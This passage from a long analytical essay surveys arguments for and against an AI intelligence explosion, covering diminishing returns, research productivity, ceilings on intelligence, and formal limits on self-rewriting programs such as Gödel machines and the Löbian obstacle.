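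Chalmers falls back on the argument that great speed and large numbers could make up for a low ceiling. Walsh replies that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, an idea he adapts from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord makes a similar complaint in Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), where he attributes predictions based on hardware speed to "some kind of hardware fetish". He says the hard part is finding out which processes to run.

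Yampolskiy answers that nobody has spent thousands of years trying to teach a dog chess, and that an old Intel 286 processor could recognize live speech if it ran fast enough. Neither analogy settles much. Walsh imagines speeding up an ability that his dog lacks, whereas Chalmers starts with a machine that can already do the work of a genius and asks what it could do with more time. Bringsjord's objection applies to people who expect faster hardware to produce that machine, but not to Chalmers, who considers software the biggest bottleneck to AI.

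### Climbing and leaping

Even if higher levels of intelligence exist, a designer can get stuck before reaching them. Walsh observes that machine learning algorithms frequently plateau on a task, after which no amount of tweaking seems to help. Chalmers considers the same danger for a "hill-climbing" process, which starts from the human mind and accepts only small improvements. He gives two reasons to think designers can avoid getting stuck.

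His first reason is that intelligence space has an enormous number of dimensions. A design is at a peak only if changing it in any direction makes it worse, and a design with thousands of adjustable features can be changed in thousands of directions. If each direction has an independent, even chance of making the design worse, about one design in a thousand is at a peak when there are 10 directions, and about one in 10³⁰ when there are 100.

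The true odds of getting stuck are much higher than in this toy model, because real features affect one another and a designer who has been improving a design for a long time has already made the easy improvements. The point about dimensions is still an argument against getting stuck, and Walsh's own account of deep learning illustrates it. He quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said that neural networks had not been breaking records in speech recognition because "they were not big enough". Researchers then found that they could still improve results greatly by using larger data sets and deeper networks.

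Chalmers's second reason is that designers don't have to take small steps. They can see a promising region some distance away and jump straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". Evolution cannot do this because every intermediate organism has to survive, but an engineer can abandon a design and start again. Leaping depends on how far ahead designers can see, and Chalmers allows that climbing and leaping together might never reach some regions. He believes the two methods can at least get far beyond ordinary human capacities, but this is a judgement, since he doesn't show that people can currently see any such region.

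*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) presents a model in which an agent improves by testing hypotheses, and greater intelligence only reduces the number of tests it wastes. Suppose that reaching the end requires 100 successful tests and that a poor searcher wastes nine tests for every success. The poor searcher needs 1,000 tests and a perfect searcher needs 100, so greater intelligence can make the search at most ten times as efficient. In the model, looking ahead or leaping across a valley between two hills changes the order of the successful tests but not the number required.

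This result assumes that each gain needs its own test. A designer who found a theory that settled fifty hypotheses at once would exceed the limit. Even if the assumption holds, the model limits how quickly an agent reaches the end of the search, not how intelligent it is when it gets there, so it counts more against a very fast explosion than against eventual superintelligence.

### Whether designers can surpass themselves

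Walsh sees no reason to treat the human level as a tipping point, as many descriptions of an intelligence explosion do. Human intelligence is one region of a spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice, and it's often unclear whether the machine has to beat an average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. Advocates may answer that humans are special because they alone can design new intelligence. Walsh objects that this assumes the conclusion, because the dispute is about whether humans are intelligent enough to design a machine that starts an explosion. He adds that even a superhuman machine might not be intelligent enough to start one.

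Yampolskiy says that some experts single out the human level because of the Church–Turing thesis. On this thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute anything that a Turing machine, an idealized computer, can compute, so a patient person could carry out a superintelligence's program by hand. But someone would have to write that program first, and being able to follow any program does not help find the right one. A cheap laptop is universal in nearly the same sense, but it does not design anything by itself.

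Walsh considers what he calls the "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest against a singularity. He thinks advocates of the singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. Chalmers, for example, expects that people will be able to improve the learning algorithm soon after they produce an AI by machine learning. Walsh questions this, because a system may learn to understand texts or prove mathematical identities without gaining any ability to improve the algorithm it learns with. When he wrote, deep learning had made computers much better at recognizing speech and objects, but only people had improved deep learning itself.

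He finds the same pattern in humans, who can improve at a particular task much more easily than at learning in general. If IQ tests had not been periodically rescaled, scores would have risen over the last century, but only slowly. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers puts the rise at three points per decade, which would add up to 90 points in 300 years.

The distinction is sound, and Chalmers himself listed a poor correlation between intelligence and design ability as one way proportionality could fail. Later developments have weakened Walsh's evidence for a wide gap between the two. Ord cites AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016, the year of Walsh's paper, and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. By 2026, AI was also helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. Ord describes these as minor examples of partial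 automation. They show that skill at other tasks can carry over to AI research, but not that it does so strongly enough to sustain a loop.

The comparison with humans is also imperfect. Yampolskiy notes that people carry their own source code in their DNA but don't understand how it produces their intelligence. He takes this as a sign that even human-level ability may not be enough for self-improvement. But he also points out that engineers can modify software much faster than anyone can modify DNA, so a machine could at least try changes that humans have never been able to make to themselves.

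Yampolskiy's direct answer to Walsh is that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans in every domain, including AI research, so it could improve its successors up to whatever limits physics or theory sets. But he assumes a machine that is already superintelligent, and Walsh doubts the steps that lead there. A machine could also outperform every human researcher and still fail to improve its successors, if the next improvement were too hard for it. Yampolskiy acknowledges that the possibility of such improvement remains speculative, so he calls this "probably the strongest" of Walsh's objections.

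According to Chalmers, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander held in the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's article that nobody can design a system more intelligent than humans without complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers replies that people could copy a brain in physical detail without much theory and try to understand the copy later. He adds that they could also use machine learning or artificial evolution, which may reach intelligence by a route quite different from the human one.

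Copying gets a machine only to the human level, but learning and evolution answer Aleksander's claim about going higher because both can produce abilities that no designer understands. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky mentions how quickly programs had recently improved at Go without anything he would call self-improving AI. The programs played far better than their builders, who had no complete theory of how humans play. Aleksander could say that general intelligence differs from skill at a game, but he would then need to explain why only general intelligence requires complete self-knowledge.

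Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation. Ordinary computers can compute only what a Turing machine can. Mathematicians have defined more powerful machines that could solve problems undecidable for ordinary ones, but nobody has built any. In Chalmers's summary, Bringsjord's main argument is that an ordinary machine can never create a more powerful one of this kind, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. A second argument is that humans belong to the more powerful class, which would mean that AI cannot even equal them.

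Chalmers answers the main argument by separating intelligence from computational class. If humans belong to the ordinary class, then so do mice and apes, and so did Einstein. That class would then already contain the gap between mouse and human, which Chalmers uses to define superintelligence. This defeats the claim that a machine has to change class to become far more intelligent. It doesn't prove that an equally large gap is possible above Einstein, but Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the upper limit.

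The theorem behind the argument also applies only to machines limited to their internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an ordinary AI with laboratory equipment might learn to use them to build a more powerful machine.

The second argument needs a proof that human thought is more than computation. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of the side opposing Bringsjord's in a debate book, notes that no such proof has been generally accepted, as other proofs of non-computability have. Even with a proof, Bringsjord would have to explain why engineers could not use the natural processes that the brain uses.

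### Intelligence and its situation

In his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet questioned whether a machine could keep raising its intelligence on its own. In his view, intelligence depends on its situation because a brain works as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A better brain alone may therefore achieve little.

Chollet's later paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) builds part of this view into his definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. This efficiency is relative to a range of tasks, and it takes account of the system's built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalize to those tasks. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less knowledge and practice is more intelligent. Skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because with enough built-in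 knowledge or practice, a system with almost no intelligence could become highly skilled at any number of tasks. A score is meaningful only for a specified range of tasks, and Chollet thinks the right range for general AI is the human one. This definition doesn't imply that intelligence has a ceiling, but it does imply that rising test scores may reflect more practice, and that an "explosion" on one range of tasks may not be one on another.

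In the 2017 essay, Chollet complained that advocates of an explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders "almost supernatural capabilities to shape their environment". Yudkowsky replied, in a piece published by MIRI, that this describes a human well from a chimpanzee's point of view. He added that the civilization of 2017 would have looked like magic to people in 1517.

The second comparison, between 1517 and 2017, supports Chollet. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. Human brains changed very little between 1517 and 2017, so nearly all of the "magic" came from techne. The chimpanzee is a better example for Yudkowsky, because no amount of time or equipment would enable chimpanzees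 to build a civilization. Individual intelligence apparently determines whether a species can accumulate techne at all, but once a species can, most of its progress comes from that accumulation.

Chalmers had already replied to similar objections about bodies and culture from two other commentators. He says that if these are essential, designers can give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. This answers the worry that a machine would lack the situation intelligence requires. But a society of machines would still have to build up its knowledge and tools, and some of that work would happen in laboratories and factories, which run more slowly than the machines think.

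## The view that each round of improvement yields less than the last

Diminishing returns can prevent an intelligence explosion even if much greater intelligence is possible and designers never get stuck on the way to it. Each machine builds a better one, but the improvements become too small to matter. Chalmers thought this was perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. It is easy to show that shrinking gains can add up to very little, but much harder to show that the gains from AI research will shrink that fast.

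### How shrinking gains add up

In Chalmers's halving series (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the first three machines account for more than four-fifths of the total improvement, although the loop never stops. If humans score 100, the first machine scores 110, the second 115.5 and the third about 118.4. The tenth scores about 121.3, and no later machine reaches 121.4.

In such a series, intelligence stays below some fixed level if the percentages have a finite sum, as they do here (20%), and grows without limit if they don't.

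The outcome also depends on when the gains start to shrink. Chalmers supposed that this might happen only "beyond a certain point". If 30 generations gained 10% each before the halving began, the machines would level off at about 19 times the human level. If 49 generations did, the machines would pass the hundredfold mark that Chalmers uses for superintelligence before the slowdown began, and the slowdown would not affect his conclusion.

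McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, objected that such a series converges. Chalmers replied that his argument assumes a minimum gain, δ, equal to the gap between the first AI+ and its creator. A machine counts as the next in the series only if it exceeds its own creator by at least δ. In the halving series, δ is 10% and the second machine gains only 5%, so it doesn't count. The series in Chalmers's sense therefore ends after one step, and the premise that each machine can build the next is false. But defining the series this way doesn't show that gains of at least δ will remain possible, so the dispute becomes whether they will.

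How demanding this is depends on what δ measures. Chalmers first describes it as a difference in intelligence, then suggests treating it as a ratio. Suppose it is a difference, the human level is 100 points, and every machine scores ten points more than its maker. The percentage gains shrink from 10% to 9.1% to 8.3%, but intelligence still grows without limit and reaches a hundred times the human level after 990 generations. If each machine is instead 10% more intelligent than its maker, this takes 49 generations. Chalmers says his premise needs to hold for only a fairly small number of generations, such as 100. Of these two versions, only the constant ratio produces superintelligence within 100 generations.

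McDermott also objected that no method of improving AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers agreed, but said his argument needs an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to keep inventing new methods. His reply corrects McDermott's reading of the argument, but it assumes that new methods will arrive quickly enough to replace the exhausted ones, and people who expect diminishing returns doubt this.

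Walsh makes the mathematical point with slightly different numbers, writing that if each generation improves by only half the last change, the system will never get beyond doubling its intelligence. This holds if the first gain is at most 50% and every gain is a fraction of the starting level. If the gains compound instead, a first gain of 50% leads to about 2.4 times the starting level. A larger first gain raises the limit, but for compounding gains that halve each time to reach a hundredfold increase, the first machine would have to be about five and a half times as intelligent as its makers.

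Walsh says that most AI systems so far have shown diminishing returns, with easy improvements early on and very hard ones later. He thinks this helps explain why many early AI researchers were too optimistic. The pattern is real, but mostly within single systems and techniques. Gains from one technique can level off while the field moves on to another, as happened in speech recognition when larger neural networks overtook older methods. The history of the whole field is better evidence about a long series of designers than the history of any one program.

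### Shrinking gains without a limit

Yampolskiy himself argued in 2015 that diminishing returns would set in quickly once a self-improving system had used up the easy improvements. In his later reply to Walsh, he points out that the terms of a series can keep shrinking while their sum grows past any finite number, as in the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on.

The mathematics is correct, but the harmonic series grows very slowly. Its sum passes 10 only after 12,367 terms and 20 only after more than 272 million. If a machine's intelligence followed this sum, with the human level as 1, it would take about 1.5 × 10⁴³ generations to reach a hundred times the human level.

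Yampolskiy does not say whether the terms are fixed amounts of intelligence or percentages that compound, and the result differs greatly between the two. The table compares several patterns of gains.

| Gain in each generation | Limit | Generations to reach 100 times the human level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time, compounded | None | 49 |
| 100%, 50%, 33%, 25%…, compounded | None | 99 |
| 10% of the human level every time, added | None | 990 |
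| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%…, compounded | None | About 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4… of the human level, added | None | About 1.5 × 10⁴³ |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%…, compounded | 1.21 times the human level | Never |

Two of these patterns start with gains of 10% and 5%, but only one has a limit, and nobody could tell which from the first two generations. The difference would hardly matter in practice, because even if each generation took only a second, the unlimited pattern would need about two trillion years to reach a hundredfold improvement.

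On the other hand, if the first generation doubles intelligence and later proportional gains shrink harmonically, intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting level in only 99 generations. Each generation adds the same amount, so the growth is steady and would look like an explosion only if the generations were very short. Yampolskiy has shown that intelligence can keep rising despite diminishing returns, but even a rise without limit may be too slow to be an explosion.

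He also replies that as a system improves, the impact of its discoveries may grow too. He concludes that it is "just as possible" that returns will not diminish. But two outcomes can both be possible without being equally likely, and he offers no evidence about how research usually goes.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Returns can also diminish because the problems get harder, even as the researcher gets better. Allen and Greaves (2011) called this the "complexity brake" in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They expected this to slow progress toward understanding the mind.

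Walsh concludes that even exponential improvement in AI may not be enough. Suppose that with each generation researchers become 10% more capable but their problems become 15% harder. After ten generations the researchers are 2.6 times as capable, but the problems are four times as hard, so the researchers' ability relative to the difficulty has fallen by more than a third. Walsh mentions that some people think theoretical physics is in this position.

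Allen and Greaves were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted a singularity around 2045. They thought his timetable would require brain science to accelerate massively, but they allowed that a singularity might still happen one day. Their argument is strongest against a route to AI that depends on brain science. Machine learning has produced capable systems without a detailed theory of the brain, so designers have avoided part of the complexity that Allen and Greaves had in mind. The designers' progress may still slow if the study of learning systems becomes more complicated as it advances.

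Thorstad puts the argument more generally and adds figures. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish live in shallow water and bite easily, while those that remain are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. He says many social scientists believe that research productivity (the amount of progress per unit of effort) eventually falls in almost all research.

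His most dramatic figures come from medicine. Scannell and colleagues (2012) counted the drugs that the FDA, the American regulator, approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. The number fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Some of this fall reflects regulation rather than a shortage of ideas, because since 1962 American law has required drug makers to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe, and the trials are expensive. The count also treats all drugs as equal, however much good each one does. AI developers have no comparable approval process, so the size of this fall is a poor guide to what they should expect.

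For agriculture, Thorstad cites Alston and colleagues (2000), who compared research spending in developed countries with the growth of crop yields. From 1971 to 1991, spending rose by over 60% after inflation, while yield growth per acre fell by 15%. Each dollar therefore bought a little over half as much yield growth as before. However, plant biology limits yields, and some of the spending protects existing yields from new pests and diseases rather than raising them.

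Computer chips are the most relevant case, because AI runs on them. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that keeping Moore's law going at the same pace took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

These cases make it hard to believe that AI research will avoid the problem indefinitely. But none of them concerns progress in AI itself, and the rate at which ideas get harder to find varies so much between fields that nobody can infer the rate for AI from the rates for drugs or wheat.

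Thorstad accepts that AI researchers would handle one cause of falling productivity better than human ones. Human scientists have to spend longer and longer learning what their predecessors discovered, whereas a machine can store enormous amounts of knowledge. This also weakens the complexity brake, which Allen and Greaves attributed partly to specialization. But Thorstad maintains that the underlying difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers. Any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first, so a machine that takes over will be left with the harder ones.

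### Exponential inputs and linear results

Thorstad's other argument rests on the finding by Thompson and colleagues (2022) that exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains, both in games such as chess and in practical tasks such as weather prediction. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in computing power will not produce exponential growth in intelligence.

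If each tenfold increase in computing power adds one point to a system's score, going from 10 points to 20 takes ten billion times as much computing power, and going from 20 to 40 takes a further 10²⁰ times as much. Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy published a similar argument on its blog in January 2018, based on the Elo ratings of chess programs. These ratings had risen almost linearly for more than 30 years, even though the programs' algorithms improved exponentially and ran on exponentially faster computers. The post raised the possibility that designing machines is like chess, so that exponentially more intelligent designers would produce only linear improvements in design.

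If the rate of growth is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence after time T grows roughly as T log T, so improvement never stops but barely accelerates. In a simple version of the model, running the process for 10,000 units of time instead of 1,000 makes the machine about 13 times as intelligent, compared with 10 times for linear growth. This would not be an explosion, but the diminishing returns are much weaker than in McDermott's series, because intelligence has no limit and the gains per year grow slightly.

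CITP says that nobody can know whether machine design is like chess, but finds it very plausible on the basis of complexity theory. The chess record gives little support for the comparison. Chess programs did not design the computers they ran on or write their own successors. Their ratings show how playing strength changes with computing power, whereas Good's loop depends on how a machine's design ability changes with its designer's. The results in Go and weather prediction don't measure that relationship either. The straight line in chess also depends on using Elo ratings rather than the odds of winning.

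In a footnote, Thorstad adds evidence from "scaling laws", which relate a neural network's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts its data) to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Loss falls as a power of these inputs, and the exponent can be small. If loss fell in proportion to the twentieth root of computation, for example, ten times as much computation would reduce it by about 11%, and halving it would take about a million times as much. Thorstad argues that on leading estimates the improvement falls short even of the proportionality that Chalmers needs.

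This evidence at least comes from AI, but it measures loss, not intelligence or design ability. For language models, loss is an average of logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct words, and no accepted formula converts a reduction in loss into skill at research. Some abilities have also appeared suddenly as models grew. Thorstad accepts this, but says the mere possibility of sudden leaps gives little reason to expect them to lead to superintelligence.

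Defenders might explain the linear results by arguing that each improvement was harder than the last. Thorstad answers that this only moves the problem elsewhere. He has a point, but if that explanation is correct, his two arguments partly describe the same effect, so they should not count as independent reasons for doubt.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, gives a different reply, arguing that critics overlook how much a small advantage in intelligence can be worth. In chess, for example, a player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win about 64% of their games, ignoring draws. Over a match of 101 games, the stronger player has about a 99.8% chance of winning. So a machine with diminishing returns to computing power could still be formidable in any contest it can repeat. This is a good reason not to call such a machine weak, but it does not show that the machine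 could design a successor with an equally large advantage.

### More researchers against harder problems

Falling research productivity need not slow progress. A field's rate of progress depends on both the total research effort and how much each unit of effort achieves. If problems become twice as hard and three times as many equally good researchers work on them, progress speeds up. Better researchers have the same effect as more researchers. This is the strongest reply to Thorstad because it is consistent with all his evidence that ideas get harder to find.

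Moore's law is one of Thorstad's examples of diminishing returns. From 1971 to 2014, research productivity fell eighteenfold, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years because companies and governments kept increasing their research effort. There were about 21 doublings in that period, so each one needed roughly 14% more effort than the one before. Thorstad says people cannot sustain this growth in effort. He cites many forecasters who expect Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the others think it has already ended.

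AI could add to the research effort much faster, since people can run as many copies of a program as their computers allow. With the same fall in research productivity, progress could then speed up or slow down, depending on how much effort each improvement adds. Suppose AI systems took over chip design, and each doubling of transistors doubled the research effort they could supply. The next doubling would need 14% more effort but have twice as much available, so it would take only 57% as long. If each doubling instead added only 10% to the effort, every doubling would take about 4% longer than the last, and after forty of them the next would take nearly five times as long as the first.

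The faster case optimistically assumes that twice as many AI copies do twice as much useful work, and that factories and experiments keep up with them. Economists can use growth models to state the exact condition for acceleration, but Ord argues that singular growth is harder to achieve than recent models of this kind suggest.

Thorstad explains in a footnote that diminishing research productivity concerns what a fixed amount of effort achieves, not how much effort AI will supply. He also notes that many arguments for the singularity already build falling productivity into their models. His evidence from drugs, crops and chips therefore cannot refute those models by itself. He would have to show that difficulty grows faster than effort, which requires his separate arguments about bottlenecks and physical limits.

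He makes a stronger case when he warns against assuming that an accelerating loop will continue. World population grew exponentially or even faster for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. But population growth has slowed largely because people have chosen to have smaller families, so it is an imperfect parallel for diminishing returns. In Chalmers's terms, that choice is closer to a motivational defeater than to a structural obstacle.

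Thorstad accepts that falling productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. He thinks it threatens research that aims to raise intelligence by many orders of magnitude, because even a small decline compounds into a large one over many rounds. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an assessment of recent philosophical criticism, draws a similar distinction. It judges the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI systems' abilities enough to affect safety within a short time.

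## Limits on programs that rewrite themselves

Most of the evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from human research on products such as drugs, crops and chips. Good's loop is a special case because the research improves the researcher. Computer scientists have studied this case directly by asking what a program can gain by rewriting itself, and have proved that some gains are impossible. But each proof applies only to programs that meet its assumptions, and AI developed by training and experiment violates most of them.

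### Yampolskiy's distinctions

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies programs by how deeply they change themselves. Self-modification changes only how the code looks, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection but still does the same thing. Self-improvement makes a program better at its task, usually by tuning it, while the underlying method stays the same. Recursive self-improvement makes a program better at improving itself, so it might replace its whole method several times. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software that did this.

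Yampolskiy's definition is much narrower than Ord's, which includes loops whose gains soon die out. He says that a true recursive self-improver would, in theory, escape diminishing returns, so a loop that runs out of gains would not qualify. Designing a faster kind of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not, because it leaves the program no better at improving itself.

One of his examples is an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. If its users apply it to its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would stop improving. The faster compiler finishes sooner, but it makes the same optimizations as before, and its own code already includes them.

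### Knowing what counts as better

Yampolskiy thinks software limits may be bigger obstacles than hardware limits. Some tasks leave nothing to improve once a program has solved them. Researchers have solved checkers, for example, so a program can play it perfectly and extra intelligence wouldn't help. A general AI could move on to harder tasks, but a program that measures its progress by a fixed test can't use that test to guide further improvement once it gets a perfect score.

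A self-improving program also has to recognize improvements. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has a particular non-trivial behaviour, such as being intelligent. This limits a search through arbitrary programs, though Yampolskiy notes that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the problem. Even then, one version may be better at chess and another at poker, and somebody has to decide which is the improvement. He adds that a program trying to become more intelligent must test for intelligence above its own level, which nobody knows how to do in general.

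This difficulty is smaller for tasks whose results are easier to check than to produce. A weak chess player can see which of two strong programs won a match, and anyone with a clock can tell which of two programs is faster. It is much harder to tell which of two research plans is better without carrying out both.

Small errors may also build up across rewrites, as mutations do in living things. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of adding a serious error that nobody notices, a program has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 rewrites without one. Later versions might repair earlier mistakes, but an error can also damage the code that evaluates the next version.

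Yampolskiy sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting could count as part of the solution, so the program was able to solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works only if "can solve" includes everything the program might eventually lead to. By that standard, a programmer who can write a chess program that beats every human already plays chess at that level. The proof therefore doesn't limit how much better the rewritten program can be in practice.

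His conclusion is more cautious than this proof. He expects the debate to continue until someone finds an insurmountable obstacle or builds a working system.

### A program that learns nothing from outside

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney (2008) tried to work out what a program could achieve by itself. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a message to an online mailing list, he asked for a model in which agents have to find their own improvements. He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which an external test selects among random changes, and any outside information about how to improve.

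Yampolskiy describes the model that Mahoney later developed. In this model, a goal is a function that scores each of a program's outputs, and a program has that goal if its score keeps rising without a maximum as it runs. Roughly, one program improves on another if both have the same goal and the first program's score gets ahead of the second's and does not later fall behind. A program P₁ is recursively self-improving if it writes an improved program P₂, which writes an improved P₃, and so on forever.

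Mahoney proved that in a sequence where each program writes the next, the algorithmic complexity of the nth program, Pₙ, grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* defines this complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, as the size of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. The bound holds because anyone who has P₁ and n can reconstruct Pₙ by running P₁ to get P₂, running P₂ to get P₃, and so on up to the nth program. A complete description of Pₙ therefore needs only P₁, the instruction to repeat, and n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. For the millionth program, n takes about 20 bits, so in this sense that program contains almost no information that was not already in the first.

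But complexity is not the same as ability. A program that plays chess by examining every possible continuation is short and would play perfectly, but it would take far too long to choose a move. A much longer program that plays slightly worse but moves within a minute would be a huge improvement. In reply to the online post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, one reader reduces the complexity argument to the claim that a machine can build only machines it could already simulate, and answers that the machine it builds may run much faster than the simulation. Another points out that a program can model the world better without being more complex.

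Mahoney's bound therefore allows large gains in speed, but it rules out learning facts about the world without input. For example, a program that has never received a measurement won't learn tomorrow's weather no matter how many times it rewrites itself.

The assumption that no information comes in from outside is false for modern AI, whose developers train it on data and test the results. A single pass-or-fail test supplies up to one bit of information, so 60 tests supply up to 60 bits. In Mahoney's closed loop, the bound would take about 10¹⁸ generations to rise by 60 bits.

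*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) defines one class of recursively self-improving systems and shows that computable, efficient ones exist in a restricted version of the model. In simulations, their running time grew with the logarithm of the number of possibilities to search, so searching a million possibilities would take only twice as long as searching a thousand. A restricted model can't show that AI research is this easy, but it is evidence against the idea that recursive self-improvement is impossible in principle.

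### Proof before every change

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a program designed so that it could never make itself worse by its own standards. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms, or basic assumptions, that describe its hardware, its initial code, the information it has about its environment, and its goal.

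The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove that switching to the new code now has higher expected value than keeping the old code and continuing the search. The machine makes the switch only after it finds such a proof. The new code can replace any part of the old software, including the proof searcher.

The machine never accepts a small gain that would prevent a larger one, because the alternative to switching includes every better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber calls each change "globally optimal" for this reason. If its axioms are correct, the machine avoids the local maxima where a designer who takes small steps gets stuck. It also doesn't have to calculate exactly how valuable a rewrite is. The proof that a rewrite is worthwhile may be short if, for example, the change would double the speed of some part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time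 to make.

The machine can make only changes that it can prove are improvements, and Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore some useful changes. He is less worried by Rice's theorem, because it concerns behaviour over infinitely many inputs, while a real machine deals with only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

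Search time is a more practical problem. The initial proof searcher divides its time among possible methods of proof and gives less time to longer ones. Suppose a method consists of 20 instructions, each chosen from a set of 64. There are about 10³⁶ methods of that length, and under Schmidhuber's guarantee, the search can take roughly that many times as long as the method itself would. The guarantee is still "optimal" in the complexity-theory sense, which ignores constant factors. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will shorten the search by rewriting its own proof searcher, but it first has to find a proof that justifies the rewrite.

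Nobody has axioms that would prove a neural network will be a better researcher if it is trained on different data. Even small changes to an AI system are hard to prove useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for an AI programmer, which may seem obviously useful but may confuse the AI if it was designed for a different setup. The system in the paper therefore makes a change and then measures whether it helped, instead of proving beforehand that it will. Such a system isn't bound by the limits of proof, but it also has no guarantee that every change is an improvement.

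### Trust in a successor

A machine that relies on proof faces another problem when it tries to build a successor that does the same. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013, and it is called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

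Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action is good. It wants to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule in the same system. The agent can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will think of things that the agent did not. It can prove that the successor will do only what T proves to be good. But to approve the successor, it also has to prove that whatever T proves to be good really is good, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this in general.

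The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, since T can prove that some weaker systems are reliable. That successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, and after enough generations the system might be too weak to justify anything useful.

Despite this obstacle, some agents that insist on proof can approve successors similar to themselves. Soares and Fallenstein showed this in earlier work, which Soares (2014) describes in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*. The agents must be able to prove some helpful facts about their environment, and Soares shows that environments with a particular causal structure allow this.

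AI companies do not prove that a new model is trustworthy before they train it, so the Löbian obstacle does not stop them from building more capable ones. It is a problem for people who want to be sure that an AI's goals will survive a long series of rewrites. If an advanced AI refused to build a successor because it lacked this assurance, it would still be able to build one, so the obstacle would be what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater, not a structural one.

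It is unclear how important the problem is, even for safety research. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this line of work, suggests assuming that one level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. This might make it easier to argue that the AI will have desirable properties. But the assumption excludes full recursive self-improvement, the case in which the commenter thinks work on the problem matters.

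### Better algorithms with the same data

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) argues that better algorithms alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion, whether or not the machine requires proofs. He applies Bostrom's concept of recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to one essential ability, prediction. To get better at anything, including AI design, a system has to get better at predicting the results of its actions. If prediction becomes too hard to improve, an explosion cannot continue.

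Benthall models prediction with Bayes' theorem. The system gives each hypothesis an initial probability, called a prior, and then adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis fits the data. It could try to improve in four ways:

- It could calculate the adjustment more accurately, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
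- It could start with a better prior. However, the prior is by definition what the system believes before it sees the data, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one.
- It could get better data, which has no obvious limit, but it would have to interact with the world to do so.

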